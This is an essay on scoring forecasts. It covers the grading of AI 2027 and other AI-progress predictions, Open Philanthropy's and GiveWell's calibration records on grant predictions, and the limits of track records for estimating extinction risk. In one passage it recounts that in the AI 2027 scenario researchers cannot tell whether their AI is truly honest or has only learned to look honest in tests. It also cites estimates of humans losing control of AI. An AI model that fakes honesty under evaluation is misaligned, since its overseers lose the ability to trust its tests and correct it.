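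Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true as written. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all being right. Lifland described this tradeoff in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), and said the team accepted it because specific hypotheses are useful even when a particular one is unlikely. The dates in AI 2027 matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the team kept 2027 because it was still the year he considered most likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

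This confusion led to misleading news stories. In January 2026 the *Guardian* and other newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says these reports compared an old modal year with a new median, and sometimes attributed Lifland's settings in the group's computer model to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had moved his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2028 to December 2030. That is a large change, but measuring it from 2027, the old modal year, makes it look about a year larger.

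The same confusion can distort the 65% grade. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median of 2030 for that milestone, or about 63 months after publication if we take the middle of the year. If the world had followed his median at a steady pace, the scenario would have scored 23/63, or 37%. A grade of 65% therefore means that progress was slower than in the scenario but arguably faster than Lifland expected. The comparison is rough, because Lifland did not expect a steady pace, and he pushed his dates back during 2025 partly because of corrections to the team's model.

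The scenario gives no probability for its dates, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. The team publishes probabilities separately. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
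|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dated forecasts will be awkward to resolve. No company is likely to face the choice that defines the milestone, so a judge would have to guess what a company would do. The forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so there will be no outcome to score if a government slows it down.

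### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The August update also regraded *AI 2027*. It estimated that progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as a central figure. The rise from 65% doesn't measure acceleration alone, because the team had also changed what it graded. It dropped the late-2025 computing predictions and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor SWE-bench result, and split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal AI models. The team also acknowledged that the scenario had wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects in mid-2026.

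The largest numerical error was about public attention to AI. The team's chosen survey showed no increase, but the team thought AI had become much more prominent and wondered if it should have picked another measure. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* trusted the survey more than the team's impression, since people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. One team member agreed that outsiders with no other information should do the same. He also passed on a suggestion that public attention doesn't belong in a measure of AI's speed. The suggestion is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing before the result was known, because leaving public attention out would have raised the grade.

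*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

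The update also records a failed forecast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast was too slow and incurs a log-score penalty of at least 4.6 bits. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, so the true miss could be much smaller. In February the same team had graded uplift as its slowest metric, which suggests that a single estimate of uplift is not very reliable.

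### The AI Digest survey

A survey can compare many forecasters on the same questions without having them grade themselves. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. The organization Sage ran the survey and posted the outcomes. The research group Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 forecasters came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

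| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
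| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but there were problems with the starting figures. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so early and late entrants were forecasting from different baselines. The revenue baseline was also out of date. Epoch AI calculates that even a better baseline of $6.4 billion and threefold annual growth, the high end of what many forecasters assumed, would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

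Four other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for those medians is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49)/3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. Sage marked the fourth question, about persuasion, as not applicable because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

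Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third, but wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question by predicting about $17 billion. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark.

### Partial credit and disputed readings

The State of AI Report (2026) is an annual review that ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. It grades most ambiguous results as partial hits, for instance when the predicted trend came about through a different company. The success rate is 48% if partial hits earn nothing and 57% if each earns half a point. The 2025 batch had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so its rate is 20% by the first method and 45% by the second.

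The authors publish a reason for every verdict, so readers can dispute it, but they don't give probabilities for their predictions. They say most of the predictions are of unusual events, in which case being right half the time would be impressive. If they thought each prediction was 80% likely, however, the same record would show serious overconfidence.

Their fixed deadlines are also much stricter than a pace multiplier. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. The AI Futures Project's method would have counted such a prediction as slow but on track. This is useful for adjusting a timeline but makes it harder for a scenario to fail outright.

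Outsiders have also graded forecasts that the forecasters had not graded themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. Two years later, an outsider who runs a website tracking such predictions graded eight of its claims and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The grader interpreted ambiguous claims as a careful reader would have in 2024. On that reading, the claim that open-source models would fade was wrong, because in mid-2026 they were only about three to six months behind the best proprietary models. It would have been right if it had meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary. The grader also stated in advance what would reverse the verdicts.

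### Scoring before the deadline

In January 2026 Cotra listed five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones she put at about 20%. If she is well calibrated, AI should be able to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by then. She said where a task was hard to test, she would rely on friends who understood current AI well.

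Cotra scored the list on August 13 in *Hurtling through 2026*, also on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Among the easier tasks, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably make a simple visual novel, and a coherent four-minute video seemed close. The models gave different answers on whether AI could organize a child's birthday party. Fable's answer was that someone had probably done it without publicizing it, Sol's was no, and Cotra left the question unclear.

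Of the harder tasks, AI clearly could not organize a wedding. Cotra had given only a 20% chance that it could write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue, but it had proved or refuted more than a dozen open mathematical conjectures. Several people told her that AI still could not explain its results well enough to write the paper. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she judged the prediction "beaten in spirit".

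Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She based this on how early the successes arrived, which is reasonable to consider, but her original forecasts didn't specify it. Her probabilities alone don't support the conclusion, because she had expected one success among the five harder tasks over the whole year and there had been one, while the easier tasks had not yet reached four clear successes.

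In October, the AI writer Benjamin Todd scored a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Many of the questions came from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025. He had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. He now writes that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

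Todd graded his own forecasts along with those of other forecasters. Three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges and two were much too slow. He also graded figures from an earlier article, which he noted weren't formal forecasts. He judged about three of them to be on track and three or four to be too slow.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines tends to make forecasters look too cautious. If AI scores 94% in September, a forecast of 32% by December has already failed, but a forecast of 99% can't be judged too high until December. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026, for example, may prove too high, but it was still open when he wrote. The misses he found, especially in mathematics, are too large for early scoring to explain them all, but a fair comparison needs a second count after the deadlines have passed.

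### From capabilities to harm

Most of these scores are for predictions about benchmarks, revenue and the speed of AI development. Almost none are for predictions about whether very capable systems will escape control or help someone kill many people. The closest are the survey's questions about OpenAI's risk levels, but those were resolved by how OpenAI classified its models, not by whether anyone was harmed.

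Accuracy about benchmarks did not settle how soon transformative AI would arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Lifland disagrees in this way with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away.

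The Second Thoughts essay argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect slower progress make similar predictions about the period before very advanced AI exists. Lifland objected that this would leave no evidence to distinguish the two views beforehand. He expects some evidence, but worries that it will be subtle enough for people to ignore. The essay's author then softened the claim to say that the predictions do not diverge "much".

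Forecasts about whether an AI system has the goals its makers intended are even harder to grade. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that the team could grade benchmarks and revenue rigorously, but nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. In the AI 2027 scenario, researchers cannot tell whether their AI is deeply honest or has only learned to look honest in tests. The team could confirm that real researchers could not tell either, but not which answer was correct.

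Cotra also gave probabilities for the outcomes that worry her most. For the end of 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI could almost fully automate AI research and a 0.5% chance that humans would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems. If neither happens, her log score will be about 0.15 bits worse on the first forecast and 0.007 bits worse on the second than that of someone who had ruled both out. She did not automatically raise her probabilities for the extreme milestones when AI achieved easier tasks early, because she had picked those tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

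## How Open Philanthropy scored its grant predictions

Open Philanthropy's staff have scored far more forecasts than the AI-risk researchers, mostly on smaller matters. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the practice to early 2016. Staff already relied on unstated predictions when choosing grants, and writing these down with probabilities would let them check their accuracy later. By March 2022 they had scored 743 predictions, more than ten times as many as the State of AI Report has graded.

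At first, nobody at Open Philanthropy worked hard to make its forecasts easy to score. Muehlhauser, who was responsible for improving forecasting there, wrote in October 2016 that the organization was simply encouraging staff to make forecasts. He was more concerned with training.

### Calibration training

In calibration training, people give probabilities for factual statements, look up the answers and adjust. Someone who is right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure learns to say 65%. Muehlhauser joined an online session run by Hubbard Decision Research. Two participants from other organizations were very overconfident on the first set of questions and perfectly calibrated on the last. Doug Hubbard, whose firm had trained more than 1,000 people, reports that 80% of them reached perfect calibration on trivia within a few hours.

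That figure comes from the people who sell the course, and trivia questions are not much like grants. Hubbard also cites a non-randomized controlled trial in which the training predicted success at real-world forecasting. Royal Dutch Shell's experience may be more relevant, because its geologists practiced on the same kind of question they faced at work. They took old sites from the company's files, gave the odds of oil at each before learning the result, and reportedly became quite well calibrated. Grantmakers would find this kind of practice harder, because each grant yields only a few results, often years later.

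Open Philanthropy hired developers to build a training app, which it also released to the public. Muehlhauser found it plausible that this kind of training mainly improves calibration, while discrimination comes more from knowing the subject.

### From write-up to dashboard

To recommend a grant, a staff member writes an internal document with the case for it, any reservations and the practical details. An optional section has a table for predictions and a tip to look through the write-up for expectations or worries that could become forecasts. Each row has a probability, a prediction and a deadline, ideally a calendar date instead of "in one year". Two more columns, for the score and comments, stay blank until later.

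Prieto gives several examples from real grants. One was a 20% chance that, by July 1, 2022, researchers would run a human challenge trial of a possible COVID-19 vaccine, which involves deliberately infecting volunteers. Another was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the United Kingdom by January 1, 2018. A third was an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" the grant. Write-ups typically had between three and eight predictions, with an average of about one prediction per $1 million granted.

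Once Open Philanthropy approves a grant, the predictions about it go into a database. If the grant comes up for renewal, the staff member investigating how it went also scores the old predictions. Otherwise, staff score them after the deadline. The possible scores are "True", "False" and "Not Assessed".

Staff can then see their results on a calibration dashboard, which groups each person's predictions by stated probability and plots the share that came true in each group. A vertical line through each point marks a 90% credible interval, the range that has a 90% chance of containing the person's true success rate. The calculation starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. If five of eight predictions came true, the interval runs from about 34% to 83%. As a rule of thumb, there is no strong evidence of miscalibration if the interval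 includes the stated probability.

### The results in 2022

By March 16, 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,448 were not yet due and 57 had no end date. A prediction without an end date can come true but can never be scored false, because the event might still happen. Of the 1,345 that were due, staff had scored 382 as true and 361 as false. They had marked 115 as not assessed and had not yet scored the other 487.

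Prieto published the results for each group. A prediction on a boundary goes in the lower group, so a 20% forecast counts under 10–20%.

| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
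| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

Prieto concluded that staff were reasonably well calibrated except when they were more than 90% confident. That exception rests on only eight predictions, but the evidence for it is fairly strong. If each prediction had a 95% chance of coming true, and they were independent, the chance of three or more failing would be less than 1%. But several of them may have come from the same grant, so a single setback might explain more than one failure.

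In the lowest group, the average stated probability was 6%, and Prieto reports that 12% came true (the counts give 5 of 44, or 11.4%). Luck could easily explain the higher rate, since 44 independent forecasts at 6% would produce five or more successes about one time in eight. The group is also far too small to test forecasts of one in a thousand.

When Open Philanthropy posted the analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that Prieto had been too generous. The commenter said that staff seemed slightly overconfident in all five groups at the ends of the scale, and that five weak signs in the same direction add up to decent evidence. Prieto agreed this was a good point and ran three more checks. The strongest evidence came from fitting a straight line to the ten points. Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1, and overconfidence gives a lower slope because outcomes vary less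 than forecasts. The 95% confidence interval for the slope was 0.77 to just under 1. But the calculation gave the group of eight predictions as much weight as the group of 151, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

Another commenter suggested that staff might state high probabilities to make a grant sound better, an incentive that a proper scoring rule does not remove. Prieto was unsure how much the forecasts affected decisions, but thought decision-makers treated them as just one piece of evidence.

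### What the Brier score consists of

The average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a set of workshop slides, splits this score into three parts:

> Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty
>
> 0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of predictions with similar probabilities that came true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate, b, which is the share of all predictions that came true. Uncertainty is b(1 − b). It measures how hard the events would be to predict for someone who knew only the base rate.

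The three imaginary forecasters from the first section show how these terms combine. All three faced events with a 50% base rate, so their uncertainty term was 0.25. Ann always said 50%, so she had no miscalibration or discrimination and scored 0.25. Ben's 80% forecasts came true 80% of the time and his 20% forecasts 20% of the time. Both rates were 0.3 from the base rate, which gave him a discrimination of 0.09 and a score of 0.16. Carl sorted the events as well as Ben but said 99% and 1%. His forecasts were 0.19 away from the true rates, which added 0.036 of miscalibration and brought his score to 0.196.

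Of Open Philanthropy's 743 predictions, 382 came true. This base rate of 51% gives an uncertainty of 0.250. To calculate discrimination from the table, start with the lowest group, where the share of the 44 predictions that came true was 40 percentage points below the base rate. The group contributes 44 × 0.40², or about 7.1. The contributions of all ten groups add up to 27.3, and dividing by 743 gives a discrimination of 0.037. The lowest group accounts for about a quarter of the total. The 381 predictions above 40% and up to 70% account for less than a fifth, although they make up half of the sample.

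The highest possible discrimination at this base rate is 0.25, and staff achieved about 15% of that. Removing all the miscalibration would have improved the score only from 0.217 to 0.213.

Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, and the Metaculus community averaged 0.150 in May 2022. Prieto warns against reading much into these comparisons. The questions were very different, and forecasters on both platforms could update their forecasts as news came in, while Open Philanthropy's staff never revised theirs.

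### Good calibration with weak discrimination

Good calibration helps a funder plan. If well-calibrated staff give each of 100 grantees a 60% chance of reaching a milestone, the funder can expect about 40 to miss it and can set aside time and money for that. To tell which grantees are more likely to miss it, the funder also needs forecasts with good discrimination, meaning that they give higher probabilities to milestones that are reached than to those that are missed.

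Staff could somewhat distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Of the predictions they rated above 50% likely, 68% came true, compared with 35% of the rest. That difference is useful, but it doesn't show that staff could pick the best applicants. Predictions entered the database only after a grant was approved, so the score covers almost none of the projects that Open Philanthropy turned down.

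Muehlhauser attributed the weak discrimination to staff producing most forecasts in seconds or minutes. People can become well calibrated by learning the limits of what they know, but to discriminate they have to gather information about the particular case. A commenter on the forum suggested that staff may have chosen to forecast the things they were least sure about. Both explanations could be true, and the published data aren't enough to tell them apart.

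Prieto was unsure whether spending more time on each forecast would be worthwhile. He reported in his slides that some staff didn't find the predictions valuable, partly because they had little connection to decisions. There is little reason to spend an hour on a forecast that won't affect a grant. He also reported that staff didn't seem to be getting more accurate over time, although improving accuracy was the first reason given for making predictions. A shift to harder questions may have hidden an improvement, but nobody has shown that it did.

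### Who scored the predictions, and which ones they scored

The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, because they were the grantee's main contact and knew what had happened. They might have chosen easy questions or resolved ambiguous ones in their own favor, perhaps without noticing.

A small number of favorable judgments could matter. If a staff member gave a milestone a 70% chance and the result was ambiguous, scoring it as true would give a Brier penalty of 0.09, while scoring it as false would give 0.49, a difference of 0.40. Open Philanthropy's total advantage over always saying 50% was 743 × (0.250 − 0.217), or about 24.5. About 61 such judgments, or 8% of the scored predictions, could therefore account for the entire advantage. There is no evidence that staff were this lenient with themselves, and they scored 119 predictions as false after giving them more than a 50%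 chance. But nobody outside Open Philanthropy can check, because most of the predictions and their scores are private.

Outside judges would reduce this problem, but Prieto saw several obstacles. Much of the information is confidential, outsiders would need a lot of background from the staff they were checking, and too many questions could annoy grantees. He was also "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to do well on it. By the time of the forum discussion, Open Philanthropy was testing a process in which other people suggested the questions. This could stop staff from choosing easy ones, but staff would still score their own predictions.

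Missing scores are a second problem. The 487 overdue predictions were not a random sample, because they mostly belonged to active grants that Open Philanthropy might renew. Nobody knows whether they would have scored better or worse than the others. If they had averaged 0.30, the combined score would have been 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. Staff left the other 115 unassessed. Some were too vague, some would have taken too much work to check, and some depended on a condition or a grant that never happened. Prieto had no systematic data on which reasons were most common. This matters because dropping a vague prediction can hide a failure, while dropping one whose condition was never met is harmless.

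Prieto also formed all his hypotheses after seeing the data, and suggests treating them as "narrative speculations". This weakens any explanation of the pattern, though it doesn't affect the counts or the Brier score. For example, he suggested that staff might be overconfident in the 70–80% group, where 65 of 94 predictions came true. If the average forecast there was 75%, perfect calibration would have meant about 70 successes. Luck alone often produces a gap of that size, and with ten groups, at least one will usually seem a little off.

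### Why longer horizons did not hurt accuracy

Prieto found no clear relationship between the accuracy of Open Philanthropy's predictions and their time horizons, though forecasts usually get less accurate as the deadline gets further away. About half of the predictions had horizons of two years or less, and 13% had horizons of four years or more.

He suggests that one reason may be that staff chose their own questions. Someone who has no idea what a field will look like in five years can skip that question and instead predict that a five-year research project will publish its results. Such a project may involve only a few predictable steps, however long they take, so its outcome could be much easier to forecast than next month's vote in a legislature.

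Results from other forecasting platforms give this explanation some support. On PredictionBook, where users choose what to forecast, longer-range forecasts tend to score better. In the Good Judgment Project, where the organizers chose the questions, accuracy fell as the horizon grew. On Metaculus, where community members write most of the questions but anyone can answer them, accuracy also fell, though less clearly.

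The finding therefore shows only that staff were about equally accurate on the long-range and short-range questions they were willing to answer. Staff began recording forecasts in 2016, so no prediction scored by March 2022 could have had a horizon much longer than six years. The finding is not evidence that anyone can forecast extinction by 2100 as accurately as they can forecast a grantee's hiring next year.

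### What the predictions were about

Open Philanthropy did not sort its predictions by subject, and Prieto thought doing so at scale would be impossible. His published examples are varied.

| Subject | Example | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The grantee hires analysts and support staff within 3 months, and senior associates and a communications person within 6 to 9 months | 60% |
| Completed work | The project finds about 100 geographically diverse advocates and groups to fund | 70% |
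| Renewal | Open Philanthropy wants to renew the grant | 80% |
| Reputation | A trusted expert thinks the grantee's work is "very good" after two years | 75% |
| Outside events | Researchers run a human challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine candidate | 20% |

Predictions about hiring and completed work concern whether a grantee is carrying out its plan. The funder partly controls renewal, and a staff member who predicts that a grant will deserve renewal may later help decide whether it does. Expert opinion comes closer to measuring quality, but the funder chooses the expert. Of these examples, only the vaccine trial is an event outside the grantee and the funder, and even a completed trial would not show that the grant had caused it or that a future pandemic would be less deadly as a result.

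Open Philanthropy (2016) published a forecast with its $5.6 million grant to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. It gave a 50% chance that in two years the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in its field, according to at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. The grant provided only about $1.1 million a year, so the center would need other funders to spend $2 million. If the forecast proved false, the score alone would not show whether spending or reputation had fallen short.

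The case for the grant depended on effects well beyond those two years. Open Philanthropy hoped that the center would draw researchers into AI safety and make the subject better established in computer science. To reduce the risk of catastrophe, those researchers would also have to find something useful, and AI developers would have to adopt it. Scoring the 50% forecast could not show how much a successful center would reduce that risk. Two staff members could agree on the forecast even if one expected a reduction a hundred times as large as the other did.

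A funder learns more from such forecasts when the predicted events don't happen. A center that never opens cannot reduce any risk, so a funder that keeps backing projects that don't get started has learned something important. Opening on time with a good reputation is necessary but doesn't show that a center reduces risk. Prieto's slides include a 40% forecast that the Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford, would run a workshop on forecasting existential risk. He marked the prediction as true because he was speaking at that workshop, but it is much harder to judge whether the workshop made anyone safer.

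Muehlhauser acknowledged this limit in an internal document that Prieto quotes. He wrote that Open Philanthropy might never know whether its grant caused a grantee to succeed, but it could at least check whether its predictions came true. The score also gives every prediction the same weight, so a forecast about two new employees counts as much as one about a vaccine trial. Prieto wrote in replies on the forum that only 2% of the predictions were about something bad happening. A grant meant to reduce a risk can also increase it, for instance by helping to spread dangerous knowledge, and staff seem to have made very few forecasts about such failures.

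The 2022 analysis also combines catastrophic-risk grants with grants for causes such as farm animal welfare. Three-quarters of the focus areas had Brier scores below 0.25, but Prieto does not say which ones, so readers can't tell whether staff working on AI and pandemics did better or worse than average, even on predictions about hiring and milestones.

### GiveWell's forecasts and lookbacks

GiveWell, a nonprofit that directs money mainly to health programs in poor countries, also began making forecasts about its grants in 2016. It has published them on its grant pages since 2021, according to its *Internal forecasts* (2017), so outsiders can at least read the original wording.

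GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reviews the 198 forecasts that had resolved out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. The results look much like Open Philanthropy's and show mild overconfidence. GiveWell found that unlikely events happened somewhat more often than its researchers expected, and likely ones somewhat less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of them came true. Finding this pattern at two funders is better evidence that grantmakers tend to be overconfident than finding it at one, though the two were closely linked in 2016 and could have picked up the same habits.

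GiveWell thought it had learned more from the forecasts it couldn't resolve on time than from its score. In January 2022, for example, it funded a program that provides chlorine dispensers for drinking water. It gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 its best estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness would be "equal to or greater than 6x to 8x cash", where "cash" means giving money to poor households. By April 2023, GiveWell didn't have enough new data to update the estimate. It plans to check the forecast once it has an update, but that will no longer test whether it could have known the answer by the original date. The threshold is also unclear, because an estimate of seven times cash might or might not count. The review also found that GiveWell and its grantees were often too optimistic about how long things would take.

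GiveWell has since begun "lookbacks", in which researchers re-estimate how much good a grant did, using what they have learned since making it. This is harder than checking whether a prediction came true. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers two grants in Nigeria. The first was $17 million for small payments to caregivers who had their children vaccinated. GiveWell now estimates that this prevented 7,900 deaths instead of the expected 4,300, mainly because each child cost about $20 to enroll instead of $40. The second was for vitamin A supplements. GiveWell had expected the part spent in the first two years to prevent 2,200 deaths and now estimates 450, because fewer children were deficient than it had thought and more would have received supplements anyway.

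The vitamin A program could have met every target for hiring and delivery and still achieved only a fifth of its expected benefit, which a score based on milestones would not have shown. Lookbacks are also imperfect, because GiveWell cannot observe prevented deaths and has to estimate them from costs, coverage and disease rates. Within two weeks of publishing, it found a mistake that had roughly halved its estimate for the vaccination program as a whole. But GiveWell could revise its inputs with new data, while a funder trying to prevent an AI catastrophe has no similar survey to show how many catastrophes would otherwise have happened.

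### Scoring since 2022

There appears to be no newer public score for Open Philanthropy's grant predictions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed Metaculus users' forecasts about AI progress rather than staff forecasts about grants. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the tournament's 111 questions, 69 of which had resolved. Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, wrote that work on internal forecasting would be less public than the team's grants, with occasional publications like the 2022 analysis. Coefficient Giving, which closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, says its grantmakers still often make probabilistic predictions. Founders Pledge, another funder of work on catastrophic risks, has published a guide to forecasting but apparently no score for its grant predictions.

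Most of the 1,448 predictions that were not yet due in March 2022 must have come due by now. If staff have scored them, a second analysis could cover more than twice as many predictions as the first, even without counting newer ones. It could show whether the failures among predictions above 90% were more than bad luck, how the overdue predictions turned out, and whether Prieto's explanations hold up on new data.

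## Why accuracy on common questions does not validate estimates of rare catastrophes

Open Philanthropy's staff mostly forecast ordinary events, and tournament forecasters mostly answer questions about politics and economics over the next few months. People still cite good records on such questions as a reason to trust a forecaster about human extinction. Their argument runs:

> This forecaster's probabilities have matched the outcomes of many questions. The match reflects a general skill at judging how likely things are. So the forecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction, whether 0.1% or 3%, deserves trust.

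The choice of forecaster matters because forecasters' estimates differ so much. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. The table shows their median estimates for 2100. The first two rows come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
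| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. This suggests that the estimates reflect both knowledge of each subject and a general tendency to expect or dismiss disaster.

Superforecasters earned their good records on a limited range of questions, in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organizers picked questions that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes, because nobody can show much skill on questions that are nearly certain. Open Philanthropy scored too few forecasts below 10% to establish accuracy in that range. Someone could be perfectly calibrated between 10% and 90% and still say 1% when they should say 0.1%, and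 these records would not reveal the error.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose Dana gives each of many independent events a 1% chance, and Omar gives each a 0.1% chance. Each time an event fails to happen, the result favors Omar by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. After n questions on which nothing happens, the ratio is (0.999/0.99)ⁿ. For it to reach 20 to 1,

> n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.996/0.00905 ≈ 331.

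When both probabilities are small, n is roughly ln 20 divided by the difference between them, so rarer events require more questions. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01% takes about 3,300 questions on which the event does not occur.

Even then, a single event would cut Omar's lead from 20 to 1 to about 2 to 1, because it would favor Dana by ten to one. If Omar is exactly right, there is still a 28% chance that at least one of the 331 events happens.

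Forecasts of human extinction can be checked against only one outcome. If humanity survives AI until 2100, that outcome will favor the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk over the experts' 3% by 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03 to 1. Someone who initially found the two estimates equally credible would then be 50.7% confident in the lower one. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent worlds in which humanity survived. If AI did cause extinction, the outcome would favor the experts by about eight to one, but nobody would be left to record it. Some researchers therefore look for substitutes for an observed outcome.

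### What the Brier score and the log score register

The table shows the penalty for each of the two AI estimates. The log score is in bits, with its sign reversed so that lower is better in every row.

| Score and outcome | 3% forecast | 0.38% forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, no extinction | 0.0009 | 0.00001 | 0.0009 |
| Brier, extinction | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Log, no extinction | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
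| Log, extinction | 5.06 | 8.04 | 2.98 |

If two forecasters give 60% and 70% to an ordinary event that then happens, their Brier scores on it differ by 0.07. That is about 80 times the difference in scores that the nearly eightfold disagreement about extinction would produce if humanity survives to 2100, so that disagreement barely affects an average over hundreds of questions.

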